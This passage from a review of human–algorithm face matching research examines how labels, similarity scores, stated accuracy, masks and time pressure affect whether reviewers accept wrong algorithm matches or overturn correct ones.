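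For Experiment 3, the researchers therefore chose which pairs two simulated systems would get wrong based on how accurately people had judged those pairs alone. Both systems were right on 90.5% of pairs. One made its errors on the easiest pairs, which between 89% and 99% of people had judged correctly, and the other on the hardest, which between 22% and 70% had. The researchers predicted that people working with the first system would overrule its obvious mistakes, accept its help on the harder pairs and so do better than the system alone.

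People whose system failed on easy pairs were 82.9% accurate, almost exactly the same as those whose system failed on hard pairs. Their sensitivity rose by 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the hard-pair group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the easy pairs still fell when the label was wrong, even though people had seldom needed help with them.

Labels, right or wrong, changed accuracy more on hard pairs than on easy ones. This fits the criterion explanation, in which labels matter most on pairs close to a person's cut-off. It also means people resisted wrong labels best on easy pairs. Their overall result was no better because they lost so much accuracy by rejecting correct labels.

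### Accepted errors and overturned correct answers

The figures from Experiment 1a give an idea of how often reviewers accept wrong labels (overreliance) and how often they overturn correct ones (underreliance).

Suppose that reviewers like the participants in that experiment judge 1,000 pairs, half of them same-person pairs. The system is wrong on two pairs in every 84, so it would mislabel about 24 of the 1,000. Participants who saw the labels answered 16.5% of pairs wrongly, so reviewers with the labels would make 165 mistakes.

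The reviewers made each of these mistakes by either accepting a wrong label or overturning a correct one. Only 24 labels were wrong, so at least 141 of the 165 mistakes were correct labels that the reviewers overturned. If they caught every wrong label, then all 165 mistakes were overturned correct labels. They therefore overturned between 14% and 17% of the correct labels, even though they knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

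A more exact split requires an assumption, because Carragher and Hancock reported accuracy on the error pairs as a change from baseline, an average fall of about 10 points. If people working alone would judge those 24 pairs correctly about 75% of the time, as they do other pairs, a wrong label would reduce this to about 65%. The reviewers would then accept 8 wrong labels and overturn 157 correct ones.

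| Mistakes in 1,000 pairs | People alone | People with labels | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 24 pairs with wrong labels | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| On the 976 pairs with correct labels | 240 | 157 | 0 |
| Total | 246 | 165 | 24 |

The totals come from the experiment, but the split between the first two rows depends on the assumption. Pairs close to the threshold are probably harder than average. If people working alone got only half of them right, the reviewers would accept 14 wrong labels and overturn 151 correct ones. Under either assumption, they overturn more than ten correct labels for every wrong one they accept.

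The table shows why a measurable bias can coexist with a large overall benefit. The wrong labels cause about two additional mistakes, while the correct labels prevent about 83. Most of the 157 overturned labels were correct labels that failed to prevent mistakes the reviewers would also have made alone.

This arithmetic also makes it difficult for a reviewer to improve on a good algorithm, because the reviewer must correct more errors than they introduce. A reviewer who caught all 24 wrong labels would still make the results worse if they overturned more than 24 (2.5%) of the 976 correct ones. If the algorithm were wrong only once in 1,000 pairs, overturning two correct labels would make the results worse even if the reviewer caught the one error.

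Some accuracy would be lost even if the reviewer never saw a label. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used ratings that 73 people had given independently to 84 pairs from the same test. They averaged each person's ratings with an older algorithm's similarity scores. The algorithm alone had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.947. Averaging tended to help when the person's own AUC was at least 0.855, which is within 0.092 of the algorithm's, and tended to hurt when it was lower. For about a quarter of the people, the average was less accurate than the algorithm alone. The labels in Carragher and Hancock's experiments could not have biased these ratings, so the losses came from giving equal weight to a much weaker judge. A reviewer with the final say can give their own judgment even more weight.

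### Actual accuracy and stated accuracy

People who overturn correct labels may not realise how accurate the system is. If so, telling them its accuracy should help, and telling them that a system is poor should protect them from its errors. Carragher and Hancock tested this by running the same experiment twice. In Experiment 2a, people knew whether their system was right 92.9% or 54.8% of the time. In Experiment 2b, they were told only that it would be right on "most" trials, which was true of both systems.

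Telling people the system's accuracy made no significant difference. With the better system, people's own accuracy rose by 7.4 points when they knew the figure and 7.0 points when they did not. With the poor system, their accuracy barely changed in either experiment, though the researchers had expected it to fall. They suggested that people can roughly judge a system's accuracy from experience, perhaps by noticing when it gets easy pairs wrong, and then give a poor system's labels less weight.

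The accuracy figures do not require this explanation, because overall accuracy would have stayed flat whether people ignored the poor system or followed it as much as they followed a good one. In Experiment 1a, correct labels raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 points and wrong ones lowered it by 9.9. The 54.8% system gave 46 correct labels and 38 wrong ones in each set of 84. If its labels had moved people's answers as strongly as those in Experiment 1a, overall accuracy would have risen by only about 0.3 points. Gains and losses also offset each other among Howard and colleagues' volunteers, which kept their overall accuracy flat.

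In the first experiment of their study of design factors, Kokje and colleagues varied an algorithm's stated accuracy while keeping its actual accuracy fixed. Carragher and Hancock could not do this because they always described their systems truthfully. Ninety-four people from German universities judged 192 pairs of male faces, half from a Scottish database of white faces and half from a database of Arab faces. The labels came from FaceNet, a freely available algorithm that was right on about 92.7% of the pairs. FaceNet made the 14 errors itself, so the researchers did not have to reverse any labels.

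Each participant judged four blocks of 48 pairs. One block had no labels. In each of the other three, the screen described the algorithm as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Participants believed these were three different systems, but all the labels came from the same one. The researchers rotated the blocks so that every pair appeared under every description.

Accuracy was 19.3 points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right, and lower than participants' overall accuracy without labels. This gap is larger than the 10 to 12 point fall in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, but they compared the same pairs with and without wrong labels. The 19.3-point gap is between FaceNet's 14 errors and the other 178 pairs, which may have been easier. Eleven of the 14 were pairs of Arab faces, while 88% of the participants were white, and people generally find faces of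 another ethnicity harder to match. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to the faces. The comparison with unaided accuracy has the same problem because that average covers easy and hard pairs together.

Overall, labels improved accuracy when participants believed that the algorithm was 95% accurate or did not know its accuracy. The improvement with the 70% description was just short of significance (p = 0.056), and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. As in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, participants' average accuracy did not exceed the algorithm's. A substantial minority of participants were more accurate than the algorithm, including 30 of the 94 in the block without labels, so these face pairs were easier for people than those in the British test.

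A statistical model that Kokje and colleagues fitted to the answers helps show whether the description changed how people treated correct and wrong labels. The model's published odds can be converted into estimated accuracies for a typical participant on a typical pair. These estimates are somewhat higher than simple averages over all the answers.

| Stated accuracy | Correct label | Wrong label | Gap |
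|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 70% | 94% | 79% | 15 points |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% | 14 points |

People who saw the 95% accuracy figure were the least likely to catch a wrong label. Those who saw the 70% figure caught more wrong labels but also rejected slightly more correct ones. This pattern is consistent with people following a system more readily when they believe it is accurate. The effect of a wrong label depended on the stated accuracy, and this interaction was statistically significant. Wrong labels did more harm with the 95% description than with the 70% one (p = 0.019) or with no figure (p = 0.045).

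When the researchers compared the descriptions in pairs, separately for correct and wrong labels, they found no significant differences. The p-value for 95% versus 70% was 0.191 on wrong labels and 0.066 on correct labels. This does not contradict the interaction, which compares the gaps between correct and wrong labels and so combines a small loss on correct labels with a larger gain on wrong ones. Each pairwise comparison uses only one of those changes, and the researchers held these comparisons to a stricter standard because they made several.

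The study also provided little evidence about wrong labels. The 14 error pairs were spread over four blocks, so each participant saw only three or four of them under any one description. The model also includes uncertainty about whether these particular faces are unusual, which more error pairs would reduce better than more participants would. Under these conditions, an effect of 6 or 7 points on wrong labels could easily fail to reach significance. Kokje and colleagues report the interaction as significant in their results but say in their discussion that they did not find one.

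The experiment therefore gives only tentative evidence that people accept more wrong labels when they are told an algorithm is highly accurate. Stating the accuracy did not appear to help, since participants did at least as well without knowing it. This kind of question is hard to settle with a realistic algorithm, because the more accurate the algorithm is, the fewer trials there are in which it is wrong.

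## What confidence and similarity scores do

An accuracy figure such as 95% describes a system as a whole, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which labels to doubt. A score could help, because the system computes one for every pair and a good system makes most of its mistakes close to the threshold. But the reviewer has to know what the score means, and a score shown as a percentage is easy to misread.

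### What a displayed percentage means

A similarity score means little unless it can be compared with the scores the same algorithm gives other pairs of photographs. ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018), a vendor's glossary, warns against assuming anything about a score without knowing the distribution of those scores. Two hypothetical systems comparing the same two photographs show why.

| | System A | System B |
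|---|---|---|
| Most different-person pairs score | 5–40% | 50–85% |
| Most same-person pairs score | 55–95% | 86–99% |
| Threshold | 50% | 90% |
| Score for this pair | 62% | 88% |
| Label for this pair | "Same person" | "Different people" |

System A's 62% is a stronger result than System B's 88%, because the percentages are similarity scores, not chances of a match. 62% is far above what System A usually gives two strangers, while 88% is only just above what System B usually gives them. If System B's owner lowered the threshold to 87%, the label would change to "same person" even though the photographs and the percentage stayed the same.

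Commercial scales differ just as much. SAFR's support page *How do I interpret the % match* explains one of them. A value from 82% to 86% means "similar face with no confidence of match", and one from 86% to 93% means a possible match with low confidence. A value from 93% to 100% is still not certain enough to unlock a door. SAFR treats a match as certain from 100% upward, so its percentages are not probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

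Innovatrics' *iFace SDK matching score threshold* describes a scale with a clearer statistical meaning. It starts from the false accept rate (FAR), the share of different-person pairs that the system would accept if the threshold were set at a given score:

score = −10 × log₁₀(FAR)

About one in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people scores 30 or more, and about one in 100,000 scores 50 or more. Each additional 10 points makes such a score ten times rarer. These rates are approximate because the company derived the scale from general data, not from each customer's photographs.

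Researchers who display scores have to choose a scale too. Mueller and colleagues used an algorithm that scored their pairs from −0.1 to 1, with scores above 0.3 counted as matches. They thought a threshold of 0.5 would be easier to understand, so they stretched the lower part of the scale and compressed the upper part. A raw score of 0.44 became 0.60 on the screen. Kokje and colleagues used FaceNet, which measures the distance between two faces from 0 to 1, with distances up to 0.40 counted as matches. They subtracted the distance from 1 and showed the result as a percentage, which put the threshold at 60%. A displayed score of 0.60, or 60%, was therefore a fairly clear match in Mueller's experiment and a borderline case in Kokje's.

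Even a scale like Innovatrics' does not give the chance that a match is right, because that chance also depends on what share of the compared pairs show the same person. Suppose a border gate checks 100,000 travellers, ten of whom are impostors. Only one different-person pair in 1,000 scores 30 or more, so probably none of the impostors will, and nearly every traveller with such a score is genuine. If police instead search a database of a million people for a face from a crime scene, about 1,000 strangers will score 30 or more, along with at most one right person, so a candidate with that score is almost certainly the wrong person.

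Lawyers and statisticians use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of reading "only one stranger in 1,000 would score this high" as "there is only one chance in 1,000 that this is a stranger". *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this fallacy as the reason people often treat similarity scores as more authoritative than they are.

A confidence score can be far from the probability that a match is correct. According to the Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), the American Civil Liberties Union searched a database of 25,000 arrest photographs for the 535 members of Congress, using a "confidence level" of 80%, and got false matches for 28 of them. The association objected that such a low setting produces more candidates with lower scores for a person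 to check. Probably no member of Congress was in the database, in which case every match was wrong, whereas about four in five would have been correct if 80% were the chance of being right.

A low score can also mislead. In tests published in 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, found that for at least 5% of images, searches often ranked the right person first but gave a weak similarity score.

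### Confidence scores on a candidate list

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether confidence scores sway people who know nothing about the scoring scale. They recruited American adults online and told them the study compared two facial recognition programs. They excluded seven of the 156 participants for guessing the real purpose, which left 149.

In one task, participants saw a surveillance image from a real investigation, showing a man wanted for armed robbery, and three candidates that the program had supposedly found. The researchers had chosen the candidates by searching the internet for similar-looking men and asking 91 students to rate the likeness. The three they kept had average ratings between 2.95 and 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were not close lookalikes. All three were presumably innocent, so the right answer was "none of them".

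The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants read that a higher score meant the algorithm had rated the face as more similar, but the researchers had paired faces with scores at random. Participants compared each candidate with the wanted man for as long as they liked and rated the likeness from 1 to 7. They then chose the man they believed had committed the crime, or "none of them".

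In a parallel task with different faces, the researchers replaced the scores with biographical details, again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes and had recently been paroled, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The table gives the results of both tasks. Its last column covers only participants who picked one of the three candidates.

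| Task | Detail beside the face | Mean likeness rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| | 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| | 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Biography | Similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| | In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| | Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated the face with a score of 98 as looking more like the robber than the face with 90 (p < 0.001), and the face with 84 as looking less like him than the face with 90 (p = 0.029). The partial eta squared was 0.10, meaning that the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside how generously each participant rated faces in general.

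The scores did not significantly change which man participants picked. Of the 149 participants, 110 (73.8%) wrongly chose one of the three men, 37 chose none and two did not answer. The 110 picks split almost evenly, with 38 for the face marked 98, 35 for the one marked 90 and 37 for the one marked 84 (p = 0.938). With so few picks, the true share for the top score could plausibly lie between about 26% and 43%, so a modest effect remains possible, though there was no sign of one.

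This is odd, because people should tend to pick the face they find most like the robber. The mismatch may arise partly because the average ratings include the quarter of participants who picked nobody. Many participants had also taken in little of what they read. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked to sort six statements about the candidates into true and false. Stewart and Kukucka kept the rest in the analysis and note that inattention tends to weaken an effect.

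The biographical details had nearly the opposite effect. They changed the ratings only slightly, and the overall difference was not quite significant (p = 0.058). But of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man with similar convictions, about twice as many as chose each of the other two men (p = 0.002).

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number. They also point out that the biographical task used only Black men's faces and the score task only white men's. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, so they may have been more open to influence in the biographical task. The wording of the final question could also matter, because it asked who had committed the crime. A record of similar robberies is relevant to that question even though it has nothing to do with the face. The similarity score, which is relevant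 only to likeness, changed only the ratings of likeness.

The experiment had no group that saw the faces without scores. All three scores were high, and seeing only high scores may make people more likely to pick someone. Nearly three-quarters did pick someone, but the experiment cannot show how many would have done so without the scores.

The design also cannot separate the effect of a score from the effect of its position. The faces appeared in random order, but the scores always ran 98, 90, 84, so the first face always had the highest score. Randomizing the faces rules them out as the cause of the difference in ratings, but people may have rated the first face more generously because they saw it first.

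### Rank order in fingerprint searches

An earlier experiment on fingerprints is a reason to take list position seriously. When police search a database for a print from a crime scene, the system returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner compares them one by one. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 working examiners 160 lists each, 3,680 in total, as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, and the researchers changed where the matching print appeared.

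The examiners were more likely to falsely identify a print as a match when it was near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. The position of the correct print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Stewart and Kukucka, who cite this work as a model for their own, add that the examiners spent more time on the print at the top.

Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), a report to the US Justice Department, appears to describe the same experiment. The researchers placed the matching print first, last or near either end of the list, and left it out of some lists. Its position mattered most when examiners spent less time on a comparison. The matching prints' scores had no effect on the examiners.

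The examiners had good reason to expect the matching print at the top of the list, since most successful searches in ordinary casework put it there, and years of such searches could have taught them to look hardest at the first candidate. Stewart and Kukucka's participants saw only one list with scores and had no chance to learn that the first candidate is usually right, which may be why their picks did not favour that candidate. Reviewers who search face databases every day would have that experience. Removing the scores from their screens would still leave the order as a cue, and Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, favour shuffling the list as well.

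### A score in place of a label

When a reviewer sees only one pair, there is no rank, so the score can influence them only through its value. Mueller and colleagues tested this by comparing the 56 Londoners who saw labels with another 54 who judged the same 160 pairs with only the rescaled similarity score. Both groups answered once without the algorithm's output and once with it, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same".

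The faces were all male and reflected London's ethnic mix. The researchers told participants that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. They also told the score group that scores above 0.5 meant a match.

Scores and labels improved performance by almost the same amount. Sensitivity (d′) rose substantially with help in both the score group and the label group, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall sensitivity (p = 0.75) or in the size of the gain (p = 0.35).

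The label group did have a lower criterion (p = 0.003), meaning that its participants answered "same" more readily and missed more of the different-person pairs. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the steady run of "match" labels, and say the scores reduced the labels' effect by showing that some matches were much closer to the threshold than others.

This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers ran the experiments one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to scores or labels, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The gap in criterion was also about as large before people saw the algorithm's output as it was afterwards. A habit picked up from earlier trials could explain this, but so could a difference between the groups unrelated to the display.

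Their third experiment provides a partial check. In it, 111 people who heard nothing about an algorithm rated how alike the faces in each pair looked, from 0 to 100, then went through all the pairs again and decided whether each was a match. They also leaned toward "match", and not significantly less than the label group did in its unaided answers. The score group leaned less than they did (p = 0.01). Labels may therefore have added little to a lean that people develop anyway when nine pairs in ten are matches, while scores reduced it. The comparison is rough because the 111 people had already seen every pair once before deciding.

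Scores and labels differed most clearly in how they affected people's confidence. For each answer, the researchers divided how far a person moved on the response scale after seeing the algorithm's output by how far they could have moved. For example, moving from "guess same" to "think same" was one of two available steps, a change of 0.5. The researchers then compared the average change for each pair of faces with the algorithm's score for that pair.

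The further a pair's score was from the threshold, the more people in the score group moved in the algorithm's direction. The correlation between score and change was 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for different-person pairs. In the label group, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.06, and neither was significant. People who saw only "match" gained about as much confidence on borderline pairs as on obvious ones, and Mueller and colleagues describe them as relatively overconfident about the pairs the algorithm was least certain about.

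In the third experiment, the scores also contained information that people could not see for themselves. Human ratings of likeness correlated only moderately with the algorithm's scores, at 0.54 for same-person pairs and 0.43 for different-person pairs, although the second correlation was not statistically significant with only 16 pairs. A high score can therefore appear beside two faces that do not look especially alike to the reviewer. Mueller and colleagues think this may be one reason people overruled an algorithm they knew to be extremely accurate.

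None of these results shows how people respond when the algorithm is wrong, because it made no errors and the researchers deliberately added none. Every change of answer toward the algorithm was therefore an improvement, whether the person had weighed the evidence or just copied the algorithm's answer. The design can still measure how often people reject correct output.

The same limit applies to overconfidence. The label group became more confident about borderline pairs, but their answers on those pairs were correct. Their confidence was too high only relative to how close the pairs were to the threshold. Doubting borderline pairs protects a reviewer only if the errors fall there, and in this experiment such doubt could only make people less certain of correct answers. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score. Their evidence is that people who saw it leaned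 less toward "match" and that their confidence better reflected how close each pair was to the threshold. It does not show that the score improved accuracy or helped anyone catch an error.

### A score beside a label

A system can also show the score with the label. Carragher and Hancock found no significant extra gain from this, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which might hide a change in certainty. Kokje and colleagues gave 75 people in Germany a six-point scale like the one Mueller and colleagues used. Each person judged 160 pairs in four blocks of 40, two with FaceNet's label alone and two with the label and a similarity percentage.

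Unlike Mueller and colleagues' algorithm, this one made mistakes. Six of the 80 labels in each condition were wrong, three on same-person pairs and three on different-person pairs. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was.

Adding the percentage raised average accuracy by 1.13 points, a statistically significant gain that came entirely from pairs with correct labels. As before, converting the model's published odds gives estimates for a typical person and a typical pair.

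| | Label only | Label and percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong label | 70% | 64% |

When the algorithm's label was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage than without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.102) and, with six wrong labels per condition, could easily be due to chance. The interaction between the percentage and label correctness was significant (p = 0.002), so the percentage's effect was less favourable when the label was wrong than when it was correct.

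The percentage also made people more certain. They chose "definite" more often and "likely" less often when they saw it, and their certainty rose by about the same amount whether the label was right or wrong. They did not notice this. After each block, they rated their confidence and the algorithm's usefulness, and neither rating was higher for the blocks with percentages.

Most of FaceNet's wrong labels had similarity values near the 60% cut-off, so reviewers could have caught more errors by looking more closely at every pair in that range. They would have needed to know the cut-off, though, and Kokje and colleagues do not mention telling them. A reviewer who didn't know it would see little difference between "match, 63%" and "match, 75%".

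A similarity percentage beside a "mismatch" label can also be misread. A value of 25% strongly supports the label, because it means that the faces are very unlike each other, but someone who takes it for the system's confidence in its answer would think the label is doubtful. Kokje and colleagues did not test whether their participants made this mistake.

Knowing the cut-off would help a reviewer less if the system has a strict threshold. Any false match such a system makes must have a high score, and Edakoth and colleagues found that people also have the most trouble spotting the false matches that pass strict thresholds. The reviewer would see a very high percentage beside two faces that look alike.

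Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Mueller and colleagues' to the label. In their view, a score shown alone makes people evaluate the evidence, while a score shown beside a label makes them more confident in the label. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways. Mueller and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before they saw the score, and they knew the threshold was 0.5, so they could recognise 0.52 as a close call. Either difference could have made them use the score more carefully, with or without a label.

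## Hard pairs, face masks and time pressure

In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, labels changed accuracy more on hard pairs than on easy ones, though people often failed to correct the algorithm's errors on easy pairs too. One explanation is that reviewers give the algorithm's answer more weight when they are less sure. Researchers have tested this by making faces harder to compare, with masks or short viewing times, and by asking people how sure they are before showing them a label.

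### Why an unsure reviewer follows the label

In other tasks too, people rely more on advice when they are unsure. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. Each person chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes the same pattern among people who asked an AI system for help with planning, and *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes it among people choosing whether to accept AI recommendations.

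In a face matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues let participants choose whether to see the algorithm's label. Participants asked for it on 26.5% of pairs, and on those pairs they agreed with it more often than when it was always shown. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people asked when they were unsure. These results don't prove that doubt makes people rely on the label, because doubt was not randomly assigned. People who felt sure may have been judging easier pairs.

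Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect the effect even if a reviewer's trust in the label never changes. Suppose that half of the pairs are same-person pairs and the reviewer believes the label is right with probability r. To get the most answers right, the reviewer should lower the cut-off after a "same" label and raise it after a "different" label. The gap between the two criteria should be

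Δc = 2 × ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because sensitivity, d′, is in the denominator, halving it doubles the gap. With clear photographs, a little extra likeness is enough to outweigh the label. With poor ones, likeness is weaker evidence, so it takes much more of it.

### Masked faces

A mask makes a pair of faces harder to match by hiding part of a face. Facial examiners often encounter masks in forensic casework, according to Noyes (2025) in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*.

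Barragan and colleagues used Howard and colleagues' task, again with labels that were right half of the time. In their first study, one group saw labels beside unmasked faces, and another saw the same pairs with a grey digital mask over the lower part of one face. In the second study, every labelled pair had a mask, and the researchers told people the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The first percentage in each pair below is for a "different" label and the second is for a "same" label.

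| Labelled group | People | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Gap in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 51 | 75% → 82% | 16% → 21% | 0.21 |
| Mask | 50 | 52% → 59% | 13% → 33% | 0.45 |
| Mask, "65% accurate" | 162 | 59% → 66% | 24% → 29% | 0.16 |
| Mask, "95% accurate" | 172 | 61% → 67% | 21% → 32% | 0.25 |

In the first study, masks widened the gap between the criteria from 0.21 to 0.45. The labels mainly shifted answers near "not sure" on unmasked faces, but with masks they also shifted more certain answers, for example from "somewhat certain" to "mostly certain" that the faces matched.

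Masks increased the label's influence almost entirely on different-person pairs. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised correct acceptances by six or seven points in every group. In the first study, the same change raised false matches by 20 points with masks and five without. Masks seldom cause real algorithms to label different people "same", since they mostly cause false non-matches.

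The formula suggests that people gave the label about the same small weight with and without masks, but had less evidence from the masked faces to weigh against it. Without masks, d′ averaged 1.70 and the gap was 0.21, which the formula predicts for someone who believes the label is right 54% of the time. With masks, d′ averaged 0.93 and the gap was 0.45, which corresponds to a belief of 55%. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages.

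In the second study, the gaps were much smaller than 0.45, although the faces had the same masks. Only the gap in the 65% group was significantly smaller, however. Barragan and colleagues concluded that reminding people of the algorithm's errors had reduced its influence. Chance may instead have inflated the 0.45, which comes from only 50 people. The 95% confidence interval around each of the two criteria is about 0.33 wide. The second study also had no group that judged masked faces without an accuracy figure, so the conclusion depends on comparing volunteers from two separate experiments.

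The gap averages about 0.24 across all 384 people who saw labels on masked faces, hardly more than the 0.21 for unmasked faces. The evidence that masks strengthen the bias therefore depends on the first study, which had about 50 people in each labelled group.

The accuracy figures affected what people believed more than what they did. After the task, people's estimates of the algorithm's accuracy generally matched the figure they had seen, although the algorithm was right only half of the time. But their answers were consistent with believing it was 52% accurate in the group told 65%, and 53% accurate in the group told 95%. People's trust also fell, even though they got no feedback. Before the task, 69% said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. Afterwards, 53% of the group told 95% and 45% of the group told 65% said so.

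The mask results also complicate the idea that people follow the label because they feel unsure. In the first study, people who saw masked faces were less accurate, but their ratings were on average as far from "not sure" (1.88 points out of 3) as those of people who saw labelled faces without masks. Barragan and colleagues concluded that people did not notice how much they were relying on the algorithm.

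However, people gave these ratings with the label in view, so the label may have restored confidence that the mask had taken away. A bare "match" label similarly raised confidence on borderline pairs in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. In the larger second study, people who saw masked faces were slightly less certain (1.97 and 1.94) than the group with neither masks nor labels (2.11). To measure doubt without the label's influence, researchers have to ask about it before the label appears.

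### Two, five and ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested time pressure in an experiment with 129 US residents, who answered before and after seeing the label. Each participant saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds, and could then take as long as they liked to answer. Participants knew that the simulated system would be right on 92.3% of pairs. The researchers rotated the sets of faces across the viewing times.

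The time limits were not equally demanding. The 10-second limit put little pressure on participants, because people usually take five or six seconds to judge a pair when they have no time limit.

The published averages give the accuracy of the first and final answers at each viewing time:

| Viewing time | First answer | Final answer | Gain | Pairs on which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
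| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |
| All pairs | 65.3% | 78.9% | 13.6 points | 16.5% |

Labels helped most when people had the least time to look. The gain was significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10 (p = 0.005), though neither differed significantly from the gain at 5 seconds. Labels made up for part of what people lost by looking only briefly, reducing the difference between 2 and 10 seconds from 4.8 points in the first answers to 2.2 in the final answers. At every viewing time, people still did much worse than the system, which scored 92.3%.

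When the label was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers at every viewing time. Hua and colleagues expected this harm to be greater at shorter viewing times. Relative to first-answer accuracy, the drop was 44.4% at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 seconds and 31.1% at 10 seconds. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant (p = 0.29), although the smaller drop at 10 seconds is in the predicted direction.

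The experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference. To keep the system realistically accurate, the researchers gave each participant only two wrong labels at each viewing time, one on a same-person pair and one on a different-person pair. A participant's score on these pairs could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100% at each viewing time, and there were six such pairs in the whole experiment. First answers on these pairs were also less accurate at shorter viewing times, so there were fewer correct answers for a wrong label to change.

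An earlier experiment by the same team produced results that followed the predicted pattern, but none of the effects was significant despite a large sample. The researchers thought that the test, a short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, was too easy, since participants did so well alone that the labels could add little. It is therefore still unclear whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong labels.

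The researchers fixed the viewing time, so participants could not choose to look less closely because a label was coming. Hua and colleagues cite a study of medical X-rays in which people under time pressure searched the images less when they had an automated aid. A hurried passport officer might do the same, but this design could not detect that effect.

### How sure people were before the label

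In the same experiment, participants marked each first answer as "guess", "probably" or "definitely". The table shows how often they then switched to the label's answer.

| First answer | Switched to a correct label | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 705 of 2,368 (30%) | 72 of 218 (33%) |
| "Probably" | 594 of 3,703 (16%) | 51 of 331 (15.4%) |
| "Definitely" | 214 of 3,217 (6.7%) | 15 of 225 (6.7%) |

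The less sure people were, the more often they switched. The two columns are almost the same, but this doesn't show that people followed right and wrong labels equally readily. Both columns include pairs on which the person already agreed with the label and so had no reason to switch, and such agreement was more common when the label was correct. The first answer was right on about 67% of the correctly labelled pairs, and the published falls in accuracy imply that it was right on only about 45% of the wrongly labelled ones.

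When people disagreed with the label, they switched to it about half of the time if it was correct and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore resisted wrong labels slightly better than the table suggests, though the estimate is rough.

The same correction weakens the link with confidence but does not remove it. In the raw figures, people switched from guesses between four and five times as often as from "definitely" answers. But guesses were right 57.1% of the time and "definitely" answers 73.9%, so guesses conflicted with an accurate system more often. If first answers on wrongly labelled pairs were right about 45% of the time at every confidence level, people gave up about 70% of guesses that conflicted with the label, about 45% of such "probably" answers and about a quarter of such "definitely" answers. The ratio between guesses and "definitely" answers is then a little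 under three.

People were wrong on about a quarter of the answers they called definite, so a reviewer's confidence is not a reliable defence against wrong labels. Certainty helped them resist some wrong labels, but it also led them to reject correct ones. When a correct label contradicted a definite answer, they kept their mistake nearly three times out of four.

Short viewing times made people less accurate but barely changed their reported confidence, which in this experiment they rated before seeing the label. The extra switching at 2 seconds may therefore be due less to doubt than to more frequent disagreement with the label. Hua and colleagues point out that people whose first answers are less accurate have more occasions to switch. A rough calculation suggests that people switched in about 50% of disagreements at 2 and 5 seconds and about 46% at 10 seconds. If so, time pressure made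 people only slightly more likely to follow the label when they disagreed with it.

Telling people that the task is hard may not affect how much they rely on the algorithm either. In *The Effect of Perceived Task Difficulty on Reliance on Automated Facial Recognition*, an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, some students read that many people find it hard to get above 60% in face matching, while others read that many people easily get above 90%. Both groups then judged the same pairs before and after seeing labels from a simulated system that was 95% accurate. Answers on a six-point scale moved toward the label by an average of 0.26 points in the "hard" group and 0.27 in the "easy" group.

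The thesis is weak evidence against the idea that doubt drives reliance. The researchers planned for 128 participants but could analyse only 43. The students' first answers were 87% correct, so few pairs gave them reason to doubt themselves. The message lowered difficulty ratings in the "easy" group but did not significantly raise them in the "hard" group.

### The false matches of a strict system

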